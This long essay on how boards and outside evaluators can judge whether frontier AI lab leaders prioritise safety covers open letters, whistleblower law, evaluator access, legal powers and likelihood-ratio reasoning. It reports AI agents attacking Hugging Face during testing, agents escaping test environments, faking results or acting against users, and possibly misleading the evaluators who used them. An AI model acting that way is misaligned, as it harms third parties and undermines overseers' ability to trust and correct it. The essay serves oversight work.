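In July 2026 employees of the frontier labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the request, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it.

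The letter is good evidence that many people inside the labs expect AI research to speed up soon and worry about it, but it is weak evidence of any leader's real priority because signing committed them to nothing. A 28 July copy of the signatory list for *Pacing the Frontier* includes both Amodei and Coxon. Six weeks later Coxon resigned, writing that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Since Amodei and one of his harshest critics both signed the letter, an overseer can't use it to tell a careful leader from a reckless one.

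The signatories also disagreed with one another. In comments that thezvi collected in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI's Leo Gao described a deadly race that the world must slow down to survive, while his colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security problems or the end of humanity. thezvi agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous, but thought this was worth accepting to get so many signatures.

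According to early counts quoted by thezvi, 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind signed the letter. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and include people in sales and other jobs far from research. Anthropic's share may be higher because its staff are more worried, but it is also easier to sign a letter when the chief executive has signed. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 stayed anonymous, perhaps because they feared an employer or just disliked publicity. thezvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. Its staff may disagree with the letter or may not feel free to sign, and an anonymous survey could help tell which.

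Employees take a bigger risk when they oppose something their own employer wants. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time. Their leaders had to disappoint their staff or risk a valuable contract, so their next actions are better evidence of their priorities than their support for a letter addressed to the government.

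### What whistleblower laws protect

| Law | Whom and what it protects | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, to managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities | Other staff and contractors; reports to journalists or outside evaluators |
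| New York's Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and many contractors, who report lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | They usually have to try telling their employer before a public body; the RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, adds no protection of its own |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants, who may go straight to the authorities and sometimes to the public | Only breaches of EU law; probably little help to someone a lab dismisses in California |
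| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 | Would protect employees and contractors who report AI security flaws, breaches of federal law or dangers to the public | Protects nobody unless Congress passes it |

These laws work best when somebody has broken a rule or created an obvious danger. An employee who watches the chief executive cut a test from 20 days to eight has learned a lot about the chief executive's priorities, but the cut may be legal and the danger uncertain. SB 53 would also probably not protect Korbak's messages to METR, even if his account is correct, because the law does not cover employees' reports to outside evaluators.

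Older laws fill a few of the gaps. California law already protects employees in general when they report lawbreaking, and federal law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. An Anthropic employee who reported that the company had misled investors about a safety test might therefore have a claim.

SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously, give them monthly updates on their reports, and send directors a summary at least once a quarter. A director can ask for these summaries now. If a lab with thousands of staff has received no reports in a year, the director should check whether employees know the channel exists before treating that as a good sign.

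### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, called on safety-minded researchers to quit in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026). He argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He also wrote that the chief executives do not act like people who believe they have a choice. Bengio has an interest here, since he invited readers to join efforts like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded. But he was frank about his own years of motivated reasoning, and acknowledged that lab staff have information and resources that outsiders lack.

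The usual argument for staying at an AI lab is that somebody less careful would take the job. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR, heard this from former colleagues, many of whom fear what they are building. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he described them as trapped between being replaced by less conscientious people and possibly contributing to enormous harm. His move is a compromise that lets him use what he knows about labs without helping one compete.

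The disagreement depends partly on whether staff can change what their leaders do. Sometimes they can, as when OpenAI withdrew its support for the Illinois liability bill after employees objected. A researcher deciding whether to stay could list the decisions the safety team changed in the past year. If the list is empty, the argument for staying to keep out a less careful successor is much weaker, since the successor could hardly have less influence.

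When a lab's most worried researchers leave, it loses the people most likely to report a skipped test. Its board could soon receive fewer complaints and better survey results even though the lab had become more dangerous. The directors would then need to keep in touch with the people who left and get more of their evidence from records and outside testers.

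## Giving outside evaluators and regulators access

A lab's leaders set staff pay and decide much of what the board hears. Outside evaluators and regulators depend less on those leaders, but they usually see only what the lab agrees to show them or what the law requires it to hand over.

### What outsiders can check

An outsider can check how a model behaves, whether the lab followed its own safety framework, and how its leaders made their decisions. A good result on one of these checks is weak evidence about the others. For example, the chief executive may have tried to skip all the tests that a model went on to pass. A careful chief executive can also release a model with a fault that nobody knew to look for.

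| What to check | Access it needs | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | The model, earlier versions from training, its unedited reasoning, and logs of what it did | Does it try to deceive the people testing it? |
| Compliance with the framework | Test plans, dated results, risk reports, security records, and interviews with testers | Did the lab finish the promised tests before launch? |
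| Leaders' decisions | Launch approvals, messages, board papers, compute requests and refusals, and interviews with people who objected | Who shortened the test, and what did they know? |

Most outside testing covers only the model's behaviour. When the nonprofit METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it the finished model, a less restricted version, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published (METR, 2026).

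Even tests of a model's behaviour may not cover the version that customers use. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute found a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

Tests just before release also come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model can do serious harm while only the lab's own staff are using it. The group added that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model.

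An evaluator could examine a leader's decisions by picking five launches from the past year and reading everything the lab wrote about their timing. The evaluator could then check those documents against compute records. If safety tests ran until Friday according to a launch memo, but the records show that the chips running them switched to another job on Tuesday, the lab has to explain the difference.

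### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI then invited METR to investigate. Two of METR's researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They set out their terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and the models' actions. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and added one of the questions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

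OpenAI first planned a two-day visit for METR's researchers and gave them about 285 records of agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the attack. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300 records. METR wrote that the extra visits substantially deepened its understanding. OpenAI deserves credit for expanding access, but its first selection shows how much an evaluator can miss when the lab chooses the sample.

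METR's researchers spoke with nine OpenAI staff in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled its researchers.

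METR's 91-page analysis and OpenAI's 37-page report came out on the same day in August (Fortune, 2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and the agreed scope did not include checking its claims. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's text, but METR could describe the terms of its work. METR stated that, apart from the cuts it had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

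More worryingly, METR wrote in a footnote that it depends on good relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting investigators next time. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its findings, and it was honest to include the footnote. But any evaluator that needs a lab's permission to return will feel the same pressure.

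The investigation reveals a lot about the agents but very little about OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI paused several evaluations in early July because of a security problem, then approved a restart on 7 July, a few days before the attack on Hugging Face. An overseer would want to know who approved the restart, what they had been told and whether anyone objected. None of the investigation's seven questions covered this. Its terms also excluded how well the safeguards worked, how OpenAI investigated the incident and what it planned to fix.

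OpenAI's decision to give METR access is some evidence about its leaders' priorities. Platformer noted that no rule required the company to publish so much detail. But OpenAI was under heavy criticism and had a lot to gain from being believed, so a leader who cared only about its reputation might have done the same.

### Altman's pledge of employee-like access

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and called on governments to require the same of other labs. Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI that day. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

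OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models work against their developers. METR is to study the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, is to help monitor and debug training.

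These arrangements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

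Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. That would badly hamper an inquiry into leaders' decisions, since people often make those decisions in conversation. But the rule also keeps rumours out of a public report, and Ilya Sutskever's memo about Altman showed how easily secondhand claims can accumulate. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

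OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. As of early December 2026, OpenAI has begun a limited pilot but has not delivered what Altman pledged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot but noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and did not mention Altman's. He thought this looked like a retreat but hoped he was wrong.

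Transluce and OpenAI intend to start a broader assessment in early 2027, and overseers can check then whether evaluators have employee-like access. That should mean evaluators can stay indefinitely, read internal discussions and speak to any employee without asking permission. Speaking freely to employees matters more now that OpenAI has dismissed Tomek Korbak, who says the company objected to how he communicated with METR.

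### Access at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has gone further, at least in its public commitments. Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) reports that Amodei promised evaluators the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company had begun giving METR employee-like access by 15 October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators would be able to talk directly to staff and "follow the decisions that govern how those models are built and deployed". If it allows this, outsiders could examine leaders' decisions as well as models.

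Readers can trust a redacted report more if an independent reviewer has seen what was removed. For a 2025 review, METR read an unredacted internal critique of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. It also saw the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below a dangerous-capability threshold. In a later review, METR (2026) listed all five passages that Anthropic had removed, judged the reason given for each, and found that publishing them would add little to the public's understanding of the risk.

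These reviews can also change what a company publishes. After METR examined the automated research part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines they had discussed (METR (2026)).

According to NPR, METR had also published a report by mid-November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development, which worried people in the field. But Amodei had already warned about the same trend, so the finding supported his public argument. A harder test will come when an evaluator wants to publish a finding that one of Anthropic's leaders broke a commitment.

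The nearest comparison for Google DeepMind is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. xAI did not take part. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations without permission, but could not have made those operations hard to shut down.

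That exercise covered models and the controls around them over a short period, so it is weak evidence of the priorities of Google DeepMind's leaders. An evaluator studying those priorities would probably need access to Alphabet too, because people elsewhere in the parent company help decide when a model goes into its products.

### Proposals for auditing

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, set out a broader plan before the 2024 US election. *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* asks how a developer could prove to outsiders that it is not a serious danger to them. Brundage's standard requires, in part, that a company's statements about risks and safeguards be complete as well as accurate. An outsider who has only tested a model can't confirm that, because a company can leave out a bad result without writing anything false.

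Brundage suggested that neutral auditors confirm specific claims without publishing the evidence. Companies could share information in stages as trust grows, and regulators could require all companies to disclose the same things, so that no company suffers for being open first. He also wanted rewards for people who expose false safety claims, for example when a lab shows its auditors a different model from the one it uses. The US markets regulator, the SEC, already pays whistleblowers who report financial fraud.

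Brundage's precedents come largely from arms control. Inspectors visit chemical plants to check that nobody is making weapons, while protecting the owners' trade secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union also ran a joint experiment to see whether they could detect each other's underground nuclear tests, and Brundage proposed similar trial runs for AI. The comparison works best for physical things such as chips. An inspector can count centrifuges or data centres, but a leader may have stated the reason for shortening a test only in conversation.

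METR has documented 44 cases of AI agents acting against users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants companies to track such cases and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It says those researchers should be able to run the models and analyse the training data. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could not run the main model involved, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

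Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisors, and misleading them can be a crime. Carrie Tolstedt of Wells Fargo, for example, pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. A lab risks much less if it misleads an evaluator it invited.

### What the law can compel

| Legal power | What it can compel | Whether it reaches leaders' decisions |
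|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports, and summaries of the risks from internal use | Mostly indirectly, through the company's account of its own governance |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A similar framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | Mostly indirectly |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Documents, information and access to models, including source code | Partly, through the records behind a risk assessment |
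| Attorneys general over charities | In California, records and testimony under oath about whether a charity is pursuing its purpose | Yes, but among the five labs this mainly concerns OpenAI |
| Securities law | Records and testimony, if the SEC investigates or an investor's lawsuit gets far enough | Yes, if the decision bears on a misleading statement to investors |
| Consumer protection law | Records and testimony demanded by the Federal Trade Commission or a state | Yes, if the decision bears on a deceptive claim to customers |

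SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but they write those frameworks themselves and can weaken them, as long as they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require an outside audit. Its most useful rule for judging leaders is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so a case could depend on what executives knew.

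California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic was earning about every eight minutes in the summer of 2026. New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and creates an office to assess large developers and publish annual reports. Neither state stations officials permanently inside a lab.

The European Commission has stronger powers. It can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can restrict the model's sale in the EU. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include giving it misleading information. A company with a turnover of $60 billion could be fined up to $1.8 billion.

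The Commission could request the record of who accepted a risk and why, if that helps it judge whether the provider complied. However, the AI Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Lawyers could therefore argue about whether the Commission can investigate how OpenAI handled it.

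Attorneys general can examine leaders' decisions most closely without first finding a false statement. They can ask whether the OpenAI Foundation is serving its charitable purpose, and California law lets the state's attorney general question people under oath. That power goes beyond the regular meetings OpenAI agreed to when it restructured. It does not apply to Anthropic, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation rather than a charity.

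Regulators can investigate any lab that raises money for making false statements to investors. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million to settle SEC charges that, after the 737 MAX crashes, they had misled investors about the plane's safety. Neither admitted or denied the findings. The case concerned specific assurances about an aircraft. Courts usually dismiss complaints about vague statements, so a lab takes little legal risk by saying "safety is our highest priority" but could take a lot by falsely saying "we completed every planned test before launch."

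Directors and investors can ask leaders to make specific statements in formal documents, where errors can carry legal liability. Anthropic, for example, is legally responsible for material errors in the document it filed before its stock market debut, even unintentional ones. Consumer law similarly covers claims to customers. But these laws mostly apply after somebody has been misled, and an investigation can take years.

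### Judging an evaluator's independence

Before relying on an outside report, a board should find out who paid for it, who picked the questions, who could publish the answers and who could end the arrangement.

| | METR's Hugging Face investigation | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Anthropic's embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | METR took no fee, but used free computing credits | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Anthropic pays Accenture |
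| Who picks the questions? | Both sides agreed on them; OpenAI set the dates | Both sides agreed on the subject; OpenAI decides on extra access | Details still unsettled; the stated role includes checking safety commitments |
| Who can publish? | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | Transluce, after redactions and with nothing on internal-only models | The evaluators, without Anthropic's editorial control |
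| Who can end it? | OpenAI controlled each visit | It ends after six weeks unless both sides agree to more | No US law requires Anthropic to continue |

An evaluator's financial ties are the easiest of these to check. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, yet it is paying Accenture, its own evaluator. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged the problem and said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but it also helps businesses adopt AI and might not want to report findings that would frighten them.

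Evaluators that refuse a lab's fees may still depend on the lab. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need OpenAI's money, but it still needs OpenAI to give it access. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and he thinks its work with OpenAI looks like ordinary contracting. Goodfire turned the offer down, which counts in its favour, but the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers.

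A right to publish is less useful if the lab chose every question. An evaluator that has some say over the questions but can't publish the answers can still be useful to a board. Transluce can't publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, but it will send its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and it can also bring the committee disputes over access. The directors could then ask Altman about findings the public hasn't seen.

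The power to end an arrangement is the easiest to overlook. A lab could meet every other condition and still not renew the contract of an evaluator who found something embarrassing. A fixed term of two or three years would help, as would a rule allowing the evaluator to explain publicly why it left.

### Security, trade secrets and capture

Giving outside evaluators access to a lab's secrets gives spies more people to bribe or hack. METR, one such evaluator, disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Labs can reduce this risk by requiring evaluators to work on site, on the lab's own computers, as OpenAI does in its pilots. Evaluators studying leaders' decisions also don't need a model's weights, and leaked minutes of a launch meeting could embarrass a company but would seldom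 help anyone build a weapon.

Labs also worry that evaluators will reveal trade secrets to competitors, particularly if the same organisation works at several labs. This is a fair reason to remove technical details from a public report and to make evaluators wait before joining a rival, but a poor one for hiding the date someone cancelled a test. When a lab withholds a passage as secret, an evaluator who has read it can state whether the secrecy is justified, as METR did for Anthropic.

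The most serious objection is capture, where evaluators gradually come to serve the company they are supposed to check. They share offices with its staff, may hope to work there, and need its goodwill to keep their access. Their presence also makes the lab look trustworthy, even if it lets them examine only the parts that are in good order. METR's footnote shows that this pressure can affect careful people who are aware of it.

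If evaluators have no access to a lab, outsiders have to rely on the lab's own account. But evaluators who need the lab's permission to return may soften their findings to keep their access. A legal right of access would remove much of this pressure, because an evaluator could publish harsh findings and still return. Until such a law exists, a lab's board can have its safety committee, not management, choose the evaluators, approve their questions and decide whether to renew their contracts.

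## Weighing the evidence and deciding what to do

By the end of a year, a lab's safety committee may have a table of compute figures, the records of a delayed launch and a staff survey. None of these proves that the chief executive puts safety first, but the committee still has to decide what to require before the next model's release. Courts and doctors often have to act on incomplete evidence too, and a board can use some of the same arithmetic.

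### Likelihood ratios

To weigh a piece of evidence, a director estimates how often a sincere leader would produce it and how often an insincere one would. If 80% of sincere leaders would keep a promise about compute and only 20% of insincere leaders would, a kept promise has a likelihood ratio of 4 (80 ÷ 20). Evidence that is equally likely from both has a ratio of 1 and should not change the director's view of the leader.

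Many public statements by lab leaders have likelihood ratios close to 1. Ma (2026) reported that Dario Amodei said being honest about AI's risks is right on the merits and, for public credibility, "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" ignoring them. If he is correct, a leader who cared only about credibility would also talk about the risks. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei has also denied that Anthropic engages in "safety theater", but a leader whose company did would deny it too.

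Ratios combine by multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

### A worked example

The percentages in this example are invented. A board starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that its chief executive is sincere.

| Evidence | Chance if sincere | Chance if insincere | Ratio | Odds of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab kept its compute promise | 80% | 20% | 4 | 4 to 1 |
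| It accepted a costly delay | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 6 to 1 |
| The staff survey was favourable | 70% | 35% | 2 | 12 to 1 |

Odds of 12 to 1 are a probability of 12/13, or about 92%. The delay adds little evidence because an insincere leader might also have gained enough from it to choose it.

This calculation probably counts some of the evidence twice. Safety researchers who received the chips they were promised are likely to be happier and give better survey answers, whatever their chief executive's motives. Mortera and Dawid (2008) explain in *Probability and evidence* that evidence arriving partway through a case has to be assessed in light of what came before. Suppose that, among labs that kept such a promise, 72% of those with sincere leaders and 60% of those with insincere leaders would get a favourable survey. The survey's ratio is then only 1.2, and the final odds are 7.2 to 1, a probability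 of 88%.

The result also depends on the starting odds. With the three ratios in the table, a sceptical director who began at 1 to 4 would reach 3 to 1, or 75%, while a trusting one who began at 4 to 1 would reach 48 to 1, or 98%. Mortera and Dawid note that forensic experts often report only the likelihood ratio and leave the starting odds to the court. The committee's advisers could do the same, so that directors can see whether they disagree about the new evidence or only about the starting odds.

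According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, likelihood ratios are now a common measure of trial evidence, but legal scholars have criticised the use of probability in court since Laurence Tribe did so in 1971. Tribe worried, among other things, that numerical evidence would crowd out other evidence. A lab's board could easily give compute figures too much weight because they look much more precise than an engineer's account of a meeting. The estimates above are also guesses, since nobody has a sample of lab leaders whose sincerity is known. Directors should therefore try several plausible ratios and check whether their decision changes. If it doesn't, they needn't agree on the exact figures.

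### How sure a board needs to be

Doctors sometimes treat patients who may not be ill. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer formalised this decision in 1975 by finding the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. That probability depends on how much harm each mistake would do. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that a doctor may treat for malaria even when it is fairly unlikely, because it can kill quickly, but will want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before starting chemotherapy.

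For a board, the mistakes are trusting an insincere leader and imposing a safeguard that a sincere leader didn't need. Suppose misplaced trust costs 20 times as much as a needless safeguard, and p is the chance that the leader is insincere. The safeguard is worth having if

20 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which is true when p is more than 1 in 21, or about 5%. A board that is 92% confident in its chief executive still has an 8% chance of being wrong, so it should impose the safeguard. It can do so while believing that the chief executive is almost certainly sincere, which may also make the conversation easier.

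The answer changes with the cost ratio. A safeguard is justified whenever that ratio is higher than the odds of sincerity.

| Cost of misplaced trust, compared with a needless safeguard | Chance of insincerity that justifies the safeguard | Justified at 12 to 1? | Justified at 7.2 to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | No | No |
| 5 times | 17% | No | No |
| 10 times | 9% | No | Yes |
| 20 times | 5% | Yes | Yes |
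| 100 times | 1% | Yes | Yes |

When misplaced trust costs ten times as much, the decision depends on whether the board noticed that the survey partly repeated the compute evidence.

The cost ratio is the average loss a safeguard would prevent if the leader is insincere, divided by the cost of the safeguard. Suppose two more weeks of testing would lose $300 million in sales. Without the testing, an insincere leader's launch has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs society $60 billion, an average loss of $6 billion. If the testing would prevent all such accidents, the ratio is 20. If it would prevent only half, the ratio is 10, and a board that puts the odds of sincerity at 12 to 1 should look for a better safeguard.

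People can also disagree about the ratio because they count different losses. If the company would pay only $15 billion of the $60 billion, a director who thought only of shareholders would get a ratio of 5 and skip the testing. A regulator with the same opinion of the chief executive would count the full $60 billion and require the testing.

The method becomes less useful when the possible loss is human extinction, because the ratio is then so large that almost any safeguard seems justified for any leader, including safeguards that barely work. Slowing a careful lab could also increase the danger by helping a reckless rival. A board then learns more by comparing how much risk each safeguard would remove and what drawbacks it would have than by refining its estimate of the leader's sincerity.

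### Whether motives matter

Some people think overseers should stop judging leaders' motives and look only at conduct that outsiders can verify. Christiano proposed this standard of verifiable conduct when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. He also listed things a developer can do without waiting for its rivals, such as slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about how well its safeguards work. Outsiders could check whether a lab had done these things without forming an opinion of its chief executive.

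Freese (2026), in *Safety Cannot Depend on CEO Character*, compares AI with food safety, which nobody leaves to a chief executive's personal convictions. Even a responsible leader can leave or become less cautious. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes rigorous outside audits of the labs, lists the apparent trustworthiness of senior leaders among the unreliable signals that people use because they have nothing better.

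The arithmetic supports this view, because a sincere leader can still fail to protect safety. Leibner's *Trust Is the Missing Ingredient in the AI Revolution* treats sincerity as only one part of trust, alongside reliability, competence and caring. Suppose one in ten sincere leaders would give in to competition or misjudge the danger, and every insincere leader would put something else ahead of safety. If the board is 92% confident that the leader is sincere, the chance of a failure is about 17% (8% from insincerity and 9% from sincere leaders who fail). Even if the board were certain, the chance would be 10%, twice the 5% that justified a safeguard in the example.

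The opposing view is that a leader's character decides the cases that no rule foresaw. Amodei has said he left OpenAI because he had lost trust in its leaders' sincerity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*. He had led the GPT-3 project, but people above him made the main decisions on governance, safety studies and releases. He said that working for someone "whose motivations are not sincere" is "not going to work". Amodei runs a competitor, so he is not a neutral judge of his former bosses. Still, if a few people at the top make those decisions, their motives affect everyone below them.

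In November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that he thinks AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". No rule specifies what evidence should change that belief. Outsiders would also struggle to prove that Anthropic's leaders had changed their minds and carried on anyway, so the promise depends on the leaders' integrity.

Rules don't cover every situation. When Anthropic's tests could no longer show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, its rules didn't settle what to do next, and its leaders had to decide. Judging leaders by conduct alone also requires an assumption about motives, because past conduct predicts how a leader will act in a new kind of conflict only if the leader's priorities stay the same.

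People who prefer to judge a leader's character have no reliable way to do so. In 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman and hundreds of employees demanded his return. Both groups included people who had worked with him for years.

The board can decide on most safeguards without settling the dispute over the chief executive's motives. If misplaced trust does 20 times as much harm as a needless safeguard, a director who is 60% sure the chief executive can be trusted and another who is 92% sure should both vote for the safeguard. Motives matter much more when the board appoints a chief executive or decides how much to leave to that person's discretion. Even then, a rule can cover some unforeseen situations by naming who decides. For example, it could require the safety committee to decide whether to launch whenever tests can't rule out a dangerous capability. The chief executive would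 still have some influence over how hard anyone looked for the capability, and no rule can entirely remove the need for a conscientious chief executive.

### A ladder of responses

Some of the ways a board can respond to doubts about a leader do much more harm than others. The figures below are again illustrative. They are based on a harm of 1 for a needless condition on a release and 20 for misplaced trust, and on the assumption that each response would prevent all the harm from misplaced trust.

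| Response | Cost if the leader is sincere | Chance of insincerity that justifies it | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request records | 0.1 | 0.5% | None against the leader |
| Put conditions on a release, such as finished tests that the committee has seen | 1 | 5% | A model that could do serious harm, and no strong proof that the leader would hold it back |
| Order an outside review of the leader's decisions | 5 | 20% | A specific conflict between records and what the board heard, or a pattern that management can't explain |
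| Remove the leader | 60 | 75% | Written findings on serious acts, backed by documents or first-hand witnesses, after the leader has replied |

In the worked example, the board would request records and put conditions on the release, but wouldn't order a review. If the lab had broken its compute promise instead of keeping it, the ratio for that evidence would be one quarter (20% ÷ 80%). With the other two ratios unchanged, the chance of sincerity would fall to 43%. That would justify an outside review but not removal.

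A leader's reaction to a mild response is also evidence. Suppose 5% of sincere leaders would refuse a routine request for records and 25% of insincere leaders would. A refusal would reduce the odds of sincerity from 12 to 1 to 2.4 to 1. That leaves a 29% chance that the leader is insincere, which is enough for a review. The board should first check whether the leader had a good reason to refuse, such as a lawyer's advice.

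The board should use a stronger response only if a milder one would leave too much danger. Dismissing a leader who dislikes the board's conditions but obeys them may prevent little further harm. If the leader evades them, the board can no longer rely on conditions and has much better evidence for removal.

The board also needs the power to carry out each response. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Christiano's statement explained that the foundation can also replace the operating company's directors at any time. Another quoted a requirement to notify California's attorney general before making material changes to the committee's authority. Using these powers against Altman would be harder. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw little chance of another dramatic firing and wrote that the new board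 was putting more pressure on the company to deliver returns. A chief executive who knows that the directors will never resort to dismissal has less to fear from breaking the conditions.

### Leaders who learn the tests

A test becomes less useful when leaders know how they will be judged. If boards start treating compute promises as the best sign of sincerity, more insincere leaders will keep them. Suppose the share who do so rises from 20% to 60%. The ratio for a kept promise then falls from 4 to 1.3, and the same three pieces of evidence give odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the leader is sincere, even before allowing for overlap. The public still benefits because safety researchers get their chips, but the board learns less about the leader.

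Mowshowitz has a similar worry about Amodei's habit of asking recruits to tell other companies why they chose Anthropic. Some recruits may name a responsible practice because they think it will help them fit in, which would give the other companies a false impression of what recruits want.

Besides spot checks on board papers, directors can use records made before anyone knew they would matter. An email from 2024 about a shortened test is better evidence than a memo written for this year's review. Directors should also change some of their questions every year, but keep a few the same to follow trends.

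### Overseers who see what they expect

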